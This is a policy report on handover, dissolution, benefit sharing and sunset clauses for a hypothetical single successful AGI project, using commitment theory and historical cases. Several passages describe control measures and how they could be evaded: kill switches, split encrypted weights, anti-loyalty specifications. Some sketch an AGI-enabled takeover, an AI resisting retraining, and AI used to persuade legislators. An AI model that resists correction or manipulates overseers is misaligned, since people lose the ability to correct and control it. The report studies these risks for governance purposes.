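# Handover, dissolution and benefit sharing after a single AGI project succeeds

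## A single AGI project and what its success would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some plans for AI governance would have one organisation build it instead. A single AGI project is an organisation with a legal or practical monopoly on building the most capable AI. The monopoly may rest on a law or treaty that forbids others from trying, or on a lead so large that nobody else can compete. The organisation could be a company, a government programme or a consortium of states.

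A single AGI project succeeds when it has, and controls, AI that could transform the economy and the balance of power. The definition includes control because a project that has lost control of its AI has nothing to hand over. No such project exists. This report is about what would lead a successful project to give up its power, pass it to others or share its gains.

### Why some people want one project

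The case for a merger starts with rivalry between developers, who have reason to move fast and neglect safety if they fear losing to one another. A single project removes that rivalry, at least among those who join. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the version in which Western countries combine their efforts and China stays outside. Pooled computing power could lengthen the West's lead, giving the project more time to slow down between human-level and superhuman AI, when safety work is most valuable. Security might also improve, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the state could help guard the model weights, the files of learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the AI. Ending the project would put these benefits at risk, because rival developers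 could reappear, the computing power could be split up, and more organisations might hold weights worth stealing.

Each of these gains is open to dispute. China might centralise in response and try harder to steal the weights. A large official project might be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had justified it as the way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. Regulation could also reduce racing without a merger. Forethought calls the overall balance very unclear and guesses that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. Competing developers have a commercial reason to sell good AI widely and cheaply, and the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. A single project could adopt market mechanisms and checks on its authority, but only as policies that it could later reverse.

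The international variant is meant to keep the benefits while sharing some of the control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have meaningful influence over a few decisions. Another note in the series suggests restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leaving others open. The note's author doubts that this is technically feasible, but if it were, the project would have a much narrower monopoly and less power to surrender later.

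### What could follow success

The project may continue with the same people in command. Its authority may instead expire under a sunset clause, a rule that ends a power or a body on a set date or after a set event unless someone renews it. In a handover, the project transfers its authority, its systems or both to another body, such as an elected government or an international agency. Dissolution ends the project as an organisation, whatever becomes of its models, staff and knowledge. The fifth possibility is benefit sharing without a transfer of control, in which the project continues but gives outsiders part of the gains as money, ownership, access or guarantees.

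Expiry, handover, dissolution and benefit sharing can occur together because they concern different things. For example, a law might give a national project its powers for five years. On the last day, the powers would lapse, the weights would go to an international agency and the organisation would close, while a fund set up earlier would keep paying foreign states a share of the revenue.

Handover, dissolution and benefit sharing can also happen without one another, sometimes with bad results. If legal authority expires and nobody collects the weights, the same people may go on running the same AI without a mandate. Closing the organisation achieves little if a successor firm hires the whole staff and buys the models. A project that shares its benefits generously may remain just as powerful, since a dividend gives its recipient no say over what the AI does.

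Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives two examples of how a project could return power: giving the weights to political leaders, or releasing its models for anyone to use. Only the first is a handover, because it puts a known holder in charge, though that holder may be no more restrained than the project was. Public release ends the project's exclusive control of its models without putting anyone else in charge, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

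Forethought recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under a time-bound arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. Draft treaties for an AGI project use the same approach. Forethought also recommends giving countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible reassurances that nobody would later violate their sovereignty. The project would not have to end under this plan, but the terms on which its members govern it would expire.

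### How the first project could become a world government

The same note explains why the project alone might choose among these outcomes. Its argument applies to the first organisation to build AGI, whether or not it began as a monopoly.

Suppose developers can align an AI, meaning they can make it act on the intentions they choose. They must still decide whose intentions those are. They would write a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave, but any such document has gaps and may need amendment, so somebody must have final authority over it. The most obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the project would then control its AGI and also the later systems that the AGI helps to build.

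AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI can do it. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI. A runaway version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person.

The project would by then have abilities that nobody else had. Unless other actors checked it quickly, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought suggests that the project might use such a lead to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop others from developing superintelligence through sabotage, persuasion or force. It might also seize the resources of space and keep everyone else out. The project would then be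 a de facto world government, and it would return power to others only if it chose to.

The point about obedience is the least speculative part of this argument, since anyone who builds a controllable AI has to decide whom it obeys. But the board's final authority may be only formal. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to answer by default to the chief executive or to the company's governance regime, and warns that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. A handover agreement with the board would then be with people who don't control the AGI.

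The later links are far more uncertain. Forethought regards an intelligence explosion as fairly likely, but it calls its list of powers speculative and gives no probability for the world-government outcome. It published the note as work in progress, does not plan to pursue this line of research, and says it holds the policy implications weakly.

Those implications are mostly about who should sit on the board. Forethought prefers several governments to one because the others could oppose any that became more authoritarian, which lowers the risk of a lasting dictatorship. Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight in advance, because AGI could let populations grow very fast, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot child-rearers. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take over the project.

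### Speed, scale and concentration

Whether a first project could get so far ahead depends on how fast AI improves during the intelligence explosion, how long the rapid improvement lasts (and so how capable the resulting systems become), and how much the project needs outside parties.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first two interact. Suppose a rival starts with the same capability as the leader and follows the same path six months later. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is never more than about 1.4 times as capable as the rival (2 to the power of 0.5). If it doubles every month for a year, the leader becomes 64 times as capable (2 to the power of 6). If the monthly doubling stops after three months, the gap peaks at 8 times, and the rival catches up nine months after the leader started. A short burst of progress therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage,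 which becomes permanent only if the leader uses that time to stop the rival.

Concentration matters because suppliers outside a project can bargain with it. Forethought points out that other countries could obtain access to the leading country's model weights by threatening war or withholding components needed to manufacture semiconductors. A private company is the easiest to restrain, because its own government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over once the danger is plain. A consortium of governments is the hardest to restrain from outside, because it would command more force, might include the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer potential adversaries. Forethought nevertheless favours a consortium, which makes sense only if its members can restrain one another, since non-members would have little chance of doing so.

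Forethought also describes a less dramatic future, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, the effects on the real world arrive gradually and existing governments cope well. A project could still succeed in that future. It might, for example, have transformative AI a year before anyone else, but courts, legislatures, suppliers and foreign states would keep their leverage throughout. They could enforce a promise to share profits or shut down much as they enforce other obligations. The more decisive the lead, the more any handover depends on the project's own willingness. Forethought says that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that the evidence doesn't rule out one that is extreme in all three respects.

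### The state of affairs in late 2026

By early December 2026 no company or government had a monopoly on advanced AI, and several companies were close together at the frontier. Their AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research under human direction. This was a weak form of the feedback loop, but it had not produced a runaway leader. The number of developers was also rising. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion.

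The clearest step towards an international project came on 2 December, when seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory for long-term research. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the initial resources at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, or about 11,400 processors running around the clock. A public consortium open to other states will own the laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The plan would give Europe a jointly owned developer, but it would not stop anyone else from building AI.

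In the United States, proposals in Congress pointed away from a national project. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process is running. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license many companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out her framework, under which Congress itself would decide whether to charter any AI firm valued at $1 billion or more, and each charter would come up for renewal every ten years. The renewal requirement is a form of sunset clause, but Jayapal had not yet introduced the framework as a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill,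 the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

The Genesis Mission, a White House programme, joins government and industry, but its purpose is to apply AI to science. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories.

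On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force coordinates federal policy and will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and the force is less like a national AGI project than its name suggests. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said when announcing it that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

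The administration does agree with advocates of a national project that coming first matters a great deal. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). His force had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play.

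## Why a promise made before success may not bind afterwards

Before it succeeds, an AGI project needs chips from foreign factories, money, skilled staff and a government that tolerates it. A promise to hand over power later, or to share the gains, could help it get all of these. After it succeeds, it needs them much less, so it has much less reason to keep the promise. Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when a promise is worth making now but will be worth breaking later, so others don't believe it.

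The problem also hurts whoever makes the promise. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes his idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, and its opponent knows that. Making a promise believable can require a similar sacrifice. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but nothing would hold him to it once he was free, so he might confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. An AGI project that wants others to trust it must likewise give them some hold over it that will last after it succeeds.

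### Good intentions do not solve it

A promise made before success may not bind afterwards, even if it was made honestly. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the same problem can arise for a government that has good aims and knows exactly what its actions will do. The paper calls a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and that the government will choose the same way in future.

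Patents are one example of such a promise. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will do the work, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use it. A government that always did what was best at the time would refuse the patent, and inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the best advance plan accounts for how the second-period policy affects people's first-period decisions, and how much those decisions matter to society. By the second period, the policy can no longer affect those decisions, so even a policymaker who isn't short-sighted would prefer a different policy.

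A well-meaning AGI project could reason in the same way. Suppose it promised several countries a share of control in return for chips. After it succeeds, it already has the chips, and its leaders may sincerely believe the world would be safer if they kept control for longer. They would then see breaking the promise as the responsible choice.

### A simple condition

If the winner cares only about the consequences for itself, it keeps its promise when

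gain from breaking the promise < chance of punishment × cost of punishment.

Success can give a project reason to break a promise it would have kept before. In an invented example, breaking the promise gains the project 40 and being punished loses it 100. Before success, the chance of punishment is 0.6, so the expected loss is 60 and the project keeps its promise. After success, the chance falls to 0.1 and the expected loss to 10, so the project does better by breaking the promise. This is true whenever the chance of punishment is below 0.4.

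The other two numbers probably change as well. Control of a transformed economy is worth more than control of a promising laboratory, and a rich project can absorb a fine that would once have ruined it. If the gain rose to 90, the chance of punishment would have to stay above 0.9. A partner who foresees this gets little comfort from the project's early good behaviour, because the project can wait until it has succeeded to break its promise.

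### Why rivals may act early

A partner or rival who expects the promise to be broken may act before the project succeeds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon studied two states whose relative strength is about to change, with no third party able to enforce a settlement.

These invented numbers fit his model. Everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so permanent control is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything permanently, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.5. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on.

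If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, less 0.5, which is 4.5. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year a war would be worth only 0.5 to the declining state, so it would accept as little as 0.05 a year, and the rising state would offer no more. Those later payments are worth 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth 1.45 in total, so the declining state attacks. A permanent even split would have been worth 5 to each side, which is better than war for both, but the rising state can't commit to keeping to it once it is stronger.

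In general, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ is the weight on the following year. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005, so the declining state attacks.

In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not because it expects an invasion later. Neither state misreads the other's motives. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses this argument to suggest a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state builds superintelligence.

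Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label. The specific cause here is the shift in power between the promise and the day it falls due. The problem would be much milder if the project gained power slowly, or if others could still restrain it at the end.

### How English kings became better borrowers

Rulers who wanted loans faced the same difficulty, since a king could refuse to repay. According to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a ruler can make his promises credible by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them, but reputation has very seldom been enough.

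Reputation gives a ruler a reason to keep his promises when he will need the same people again. It matters less when he finds someone else to rely on. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. Reputation also matters less in a major war, when a ruler who may not survive cares little about future loans. Fearon adds the case of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again can't keep them honest, because whoever is betrayed first will be dead. A project that expects to dominate permanently is in a similar position, because it will no longer need its old partners and they will be unable to retaliate.

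The early Stuart kings were notoriously bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and his creditors waited until 1628 for their money. After James II lost the throne in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of loans or taxes. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the government.

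The figures don't show which reform mattered, or how much. England was at war with France for most of those years and needed to borrow far more. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed? (2012)* reports that critics also say the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The paper itself credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

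North and Weingast's explanation of why the settlement held is more useful here than the debt figures. Parliament's supporters had removed two kings and could credibly threaten to remove another. In return for accepting limits, William III received enough tax revenue to fight France, which he risked losing if he broke the agreement. Earlier in the century, the Crown's opponents would probably have failed if the king had had a standing army. In the 1680s, the Crown nearly escaped control by issuing new charters to many boroughs, which disenfranchised much of the opposition. Those boroughs returned 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party opposed to the king. A successful AGI project could be in the position of a king who has his own army and income and can influence who sits in Parliament.

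### Who could still punish a winner

By definition, nobody can defeat a project with a decisive lead. But the possible enforcers would lose their power at different times, because their power depends on different things. These are rough estimates of what each could do.

| Enforcer | Small lead | Large lead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can fine the project or order it to perform | Can still rule against it, if officials dare to enforce the ruling | Cannot enforce a ruling |
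| Legislature | Can cut funding, change the law or remove leaders | Can act if it moves quickly and still commands the police and army | Acts only with the project's consent |
| Staff | Can leave, refuse orders or expose misconduct | Lose influence as AI takes over their work | Can do little, because the project no longer needs them |
| Allies that supply chips | Can stop deliveries | Can slow expansion, but the project keeps the chips it has | Can do little if the project makes its own chips or seizes theirs |
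| Rival states | Can catch up or retaliate | Can threaten sabotage or war, at growing risk to themselves | Cannot win |

Courts have the least power over a project that the government runs, because the officials who would enforce a ruling against the government also work for it.

Chip suppliers have most influence while the project is still expanding. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes threats that could make the United States join an international project. Chip suppliers could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States or to supply China instead, and other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American projects or to close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they think AGI is close. The threats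 would be much less useful for enforcing the terms years later, when the project had a large stock of chips and could design better ones.

The agreement could also weaken its own enforcement. Under Forethought's plan, members would stop training frontier models outside the project. That reduces racing, but it leaves them without a comparable AI of their own if the project's operator breaks its promise.

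### Restraints built into the project

Partners who doubt they could punish the winner later can instead try to limit what it can physically do. Forethought's proposed treaty for the "Intelsat for AGI" project would place half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The aim is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

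Spreading the sites across countries prevents any one government from seizing all the computing power. It would still have the half on its own soil, which might be enough to run the AI and use it to build more capacity. The host could also seize a site and disconnect the shutdown switch before a partner decided to use it. And partners may hesitate to shut down systems that their own hospitals and armies rely on.

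Security measures can also make a promise harder to enforce. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government and proposes keeping its data centres off outside networks. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the president would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. Foreign partners would need their own people on site or control of something outside the project, such as its electricity supply, but the host could expel those people or build its own power station.

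Forethought would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. That is six of the nine founders in the draft treaty, so any four could block this. The United States could not unlock the weights alone, or with only the other four members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

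Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which may be hard to meet. A running AI normally uses unlocked weights, so whoever operates the computers might copy them during a session the founders had approved. Six founders could also collude against the other three. The lock protects only one set of files, and an operator that kept the researchers, the methods and enough chips could train a replacement, and might already have the AI's help. Split weights therefore work best when the computing power is divided too.

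Another restraint is that the AI itself may refuse orders. Under the draft treaty, the AI's specification should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and changing such constraints would require a two-thirds vote. If the training worked, the AI would refuse a leader's order to help him seize power. This could make up for some of the protection lost when AI replaces staff who might have refused the same order.

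The specification fails if someone retrains the AI under different rules, or secretly trains it to obey that person from the start. Partners would need to inspect the training, because publishing the specification doesn't prove that the AI follows it. A rule against loyalty to one person wouldn't stop six governments from conspiring. An AI that resisted all retraining would be harder to corrupt, but its developers would struggle to correct honest mistakes in its specification.

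The final restraint is legal. Hastings-Woodhouse, drawing on interviews with experts, proposes seven safety features:

- channels through which staff can report dangers quickly and dissent without retaliation
- rules for pausing, under which any technical worker could stop a training run for a short time
- a civilian-led board with authority from Congress
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
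- a unit that follows foreign AI programmes and plans for crises
- research into ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan that limits how far AI may automate AI research.

Her AGI board would have more power than many existing overseers because its decisions would be binding. The US Department of Energy, for example, must respond to the recommendations of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but need not accept them. A supermajority of the AGI board would have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems.

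This could stop the project's managers from building a stronger AI without permission, but it wouldn't secure a handover. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately confines the board, as far as possible, to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to others. She treats the concentration of power as outside the scope of her work. A president might also choose compliant board members, or the managers might ignore a vote. She does ask the project to prepare for an "internal coup", in which insiders try to seize power, and says the response may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Military intervention works only while the army is stronger than the insiders' AI.

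### Reasons a winner might keep its word

The simple condition assumes that leaders place no value on honesty. With the earlier numbers, the expected punishment after success is 10 and the gain from breaking the promise is 40, so a leader who values keeping his word at more than 30 would still keep it. Forethought thinks the desire for authoritarian rule is fairly unusual among leaders of democracies, which is one of its reasons for preferring a coalition. But partners can't be sure of a leader's character, and someone else may hold office when the promise falls due. Even a decent leader might decide, like Kydland and Prescott's well-meaning government, that the promise no longer serves the public.

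A winner may also want legitimacy, and this motive might remain after it gains a decisive lead, because forcing people to obey wouldn't give it their free consent. Legitimacy would matter most to leaders who wanted an honoured place in history or had to live among the people they had deceived. Nobody knows how much power such leaders would give up for it.

If the project's power grows gradually, partners can get something firmer than a promise. Suppose the chance of punishment fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 over five years. It would stay above the threshold of 0.4 for the first two years, and during that time partners could insist on receiving chips, technical knowledge and control of data centres instead of relying on a promise to deliver them later. The project might agree willingly. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may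 prevent an attack.

Limits on automated research could lengthen this period. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made development 30 times faster, human overseers might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work. She recommends a hard limit on the speed-up. Partners would still have to use the time well, which may be hard while the project is doing nothing wrong and each month's loss of influence seems too small to justify a confrontation.

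## Sunset clauses: powers that end by date or event

A sunset clause lets partners decide in advance when to reconsider a project's powers. The powers end on the set date unless the project's supporters win a vote to renew them, so opponents don't need to win a vote to remove them, as they would under a permanent law.

### Why the default matters

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a great deal because passing any law is slow and difficult. In the United States, it normally takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature. When the first Congress debated an expiry date for its import duties, some members thought a date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without one, the president or a single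 house could block the repeal. With an expiry date, those who want the power to continue face these obstacles instead.

The US Constitution applies this idea to the army, which Congress may not fund for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in the Federalist Papers, arguing that legislators would have to vote on the army in front of their constituents at least every two years, and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Anyone who wanted an army large enough to threaten liberty would, in his view, have to hold a coalition together through many votes.

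Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct. Temporary laws may be easier to pass, and legislators may examine them less closely at renewal. Kysar (2011) also doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013) report in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* that some critics go further and call such clauses the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad laws through parliament. A legislature that would refuse an AGI project a permanent monopoly might grant it a temporary one and then keep renewing it, in which case the clause would have made things worse.

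### What the drafters have to decide

A sunset clause can end a power on a date or after an event. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date may have little to do with whether the power is still needed. An event can match the need more closely, as when Congress tied the First War Powers Act of 1941 to the end of the war. However, somebody has to declare that the event has happened. A clause can also use both and end the power at whichever comes first.

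Past limits and proposals range from 60 days for an oil duty in El Salvador to the 19 years that Thomas Jefferson wanted for every law and constitution. James Madison objected to Jefferson's idea because he thought lobbying and faction would make each changeover unstable. Short terms give opponents more chances to end a power, though frequent votes can become a formality. Drafters can also cap the number of renewals, so that even a popular power eventually ends.

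The majority required for renewal can determine whether a project keeps its powers. If 60 members of a 100-member legislature vote to renew them and 40 vote against, the powers continue under a simple majority rule but end under a two-thirds rule, which requires 67 votes. When all members vote, 50 opponents are enough to end the powers under the first rule and 34 under the second.

Under a two-thirds rule, those 34 members could close a project that the other 66 believe is preventing a catastrophe, or demand favours for their votes. The rule is also easy to evade if it is in an ordinary law, because a simple majority can repeal it or grant the same powers again under a new name. It needs to be in a constitution, a treaty or another text that a simple majority can't change. South Africa's constitution has a compromise. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly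 extends it, for at most three months at a time. A simple majority can grant the first extension, but later ones need 60%.

Finally, someone has to deal with what the power leaves behind. The first US federal bankruptcy law, passed in 1800 for about five years, allowed officials to finish any case they had opened before it expired. An AGI project would leave behind much more, including model weights, data, computers and staff who know how to build the AI again.

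### Rome's six-month dictators

The Roman Republic used a strict sunset clause for about three centuries. In a crisis, a consul (one of the two chief magistrates) could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request and for a stated task. The dictator had to leave office when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an enemy army and returned to his farm in about two weeks. The early stories are partly legend, but Rome appointed dozens of dictators before 202 BC, and none made himself permanent ruler.

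The time limit was only part of the reason Roman dictators gave up power. A dictator led citizen soldiers who expected to go home after the campaign. The consuls stayed in office beneath him and were ready to resume command. After stepping down, he also had to live among aristocrats of his own rank, who could prosecute him or end his career.

By the first century BC, generals commanded armies that relied on them for pay and land. Sulla captured Rome with such an army in 82 BC, and the Romans then passed a law making him dictator with no fixed term, to rewrite the laws and settle the state. He killed or exiled his opponents and remade the constitution. He resigned within about three years, by choice and not because of the six-month rule.

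Julius Caesar held his first dictatorship, in 49 BC, for 11 days, while he arranged elections. After further victories in the civil war he received longer terms, including one of ten years in 46 BC, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him about a month later. Both men were able to stay past six months because the bodies that could change the limit were in no position to refuse, and changed it for them.

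### America's permanent emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit the president's emergency powers. An emergency under the Act ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only publishing a short notice. The president therefore both uses the powers and decides whether they continue.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. By the dates in the list, the president renewed 44 emergencies in the preceding year, 24 of them more than ten years old, and declared three new ones. The status of a few others is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48. According to Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*, the president then declared another on 27 August to protect the power grid.

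The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but Ronald Reagan renewed the emergency every year he was in office, and so has every president since (Little, 2025). Another emergency, declared in 2003, protected Iraqi assets. The president ended its substantive provisions in 2014, yet the Brennan Center records its latest renewal in May 2026.

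In September 2026 Donald Trump renewed the national emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A companion order lets the government impose sanctions on suspected terrorists. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that renewals of that order continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

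The original Act gave Congress a stronger check by letting simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress now needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In the legislature of 100, that takes 67 opponents, whereas 34 could block an extension under a two-thirds renewal rule. Majorities in both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but they could not override his veto. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

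Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, interviewed by KTTZ (2025), described a reform bill under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress acted. Those who want the power would again have to persuade Congress to act. But Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers. A badly designed sunset clause is therefore hard to fix, because the holder of the power can block changes to it.

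Moving the decision to a legislature may not be enough either. In October 2016 the British House of Commons renewed, without a debate, the home secretary's power to impose restrictions on terrorism suspects, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Blackbourn's *Do sunset clauses work?* (2016) found that sunset clauses in British and Australian anti-terrorism laws rarely ended the measures. She infers from parliamentary debates that legislators instead wanted to make parliament look again at exceptional powers passed in haste. That has some value, but it would do little to reassure a country that had joined an AGI project because it expected the project to end.

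### The surveillance power that lapsed

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the 2001 attacks, widened the government's power to obtain business records in intelligence investigations. It was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it briefly, renewed it in March 2006, and renewed it several more times over the next few years.

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The section was next due to expire on 1 June 2015. National Review's *It's time we gave every law a time limit* argues that the deadline made it impossible for Congress to ignore the public's reaction. The power lapsed for a day, and Congress then restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The clause worked much as Hamilton had hoped, because opponents had new information and supporters had to make concessions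 to win their votes.

Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a bill to renew it, but the bills differed in the details, and the House dropped the matter after Trump threatened a veto. The power ended without a vote to end it because the people involved disagreed, even though most of them wanted to keep some version of it.

Section 215 did not lapse completely at its deadline. Investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before then, and an older, narrower power to obtain records came back into force. The National Security Agency had already shut down the phone-records programme that replaced the bulk collection.

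### Why some powers ended and others became routine

The sunset clauses that ended powers required someone other than the holder to approve any renewal. The American ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. The law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, lapsed in 1999 after several renewals. Extending either law required a new Act of Congress, and supporters failed to pass one. By contrast, the president can continue an emergency under the National Emergencies Act with only a signature.

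*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a model of why, when a vote is required, some legislatures refuse to renew a temporary law and others renew it with little resistance. In the model, the law's survival depends on the permanent policy that would return without it, and on whether the legislators and officials who can block a renewal would accept that policy. This fits section 215, since by 2020 investigators had other ways to get many records. It also fits the sanctions order that Wood described, where the people in charge thought a lapse was out of the question.

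A change of government can also affect whether a power is renewed. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes that the Act expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency. His party had used it against its opponents, who had just won the election and had no wish to keep it.

When a power expires, a government may continue it under a different legal authority. In 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, he imposed new ones under a statute that limited them to 150 days. On the day the limit ran out, he announced tariffs under another statute that has no such limit (Richardson 2026, *July 26, 2026*). Courts sometimes prevent this. When Congress let a ban on evictions expire during the pandemic, the Biden administration extended it on its own authority. The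 Supreme Court invalidated the extension (City Journal, *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*), and the administration obeyed the ruling.

### A sunset clause for an AGI project

A date that looks prudent today could be far too late if AI progress becomes very fast. Even a one-year limit, much shorter than the five years in one draft treaty for an AGI project, could be too long. If the capability of the project's AI doubles once a year, it will be twice as capable when the vote is held at the end of that year, but if it doubles every month, it will be 4,096 times as capable, and the vote may come long after anyone could enforce the result. A vote triggered by a jump in capability would adapt better to the pace of progress, provided that the project can't hide the jump.

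The date could also come too early. If the project's powers were about to expire while it was still testing whether its newest AI was safe, and nobody else was ready to guard the weights, legislators would probably renew the powers even if they distrusted the project, because letting them lapse would be worse. The project's leaders could anticipate this and would have little reason to prepare a successor. The clause should therefore set up the successor well before the deadline, with its own staff, money and secure computers. Legislators could then let the project's powers lapse without fearing the consequences.

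By the time of the vote, the legislature may depend on the project's AI for advice, its profits for tax revenue and its weapons for defence. The project could also use the AI to work out how to persuade each member. It might win a two-thirds vote as easily as Caesar won his extensions. Holding votes early would help, while the legislature could still cut off the project's money and chips. Giving some votes to foreign governments would also help, as long as they didn't depend on the project too.

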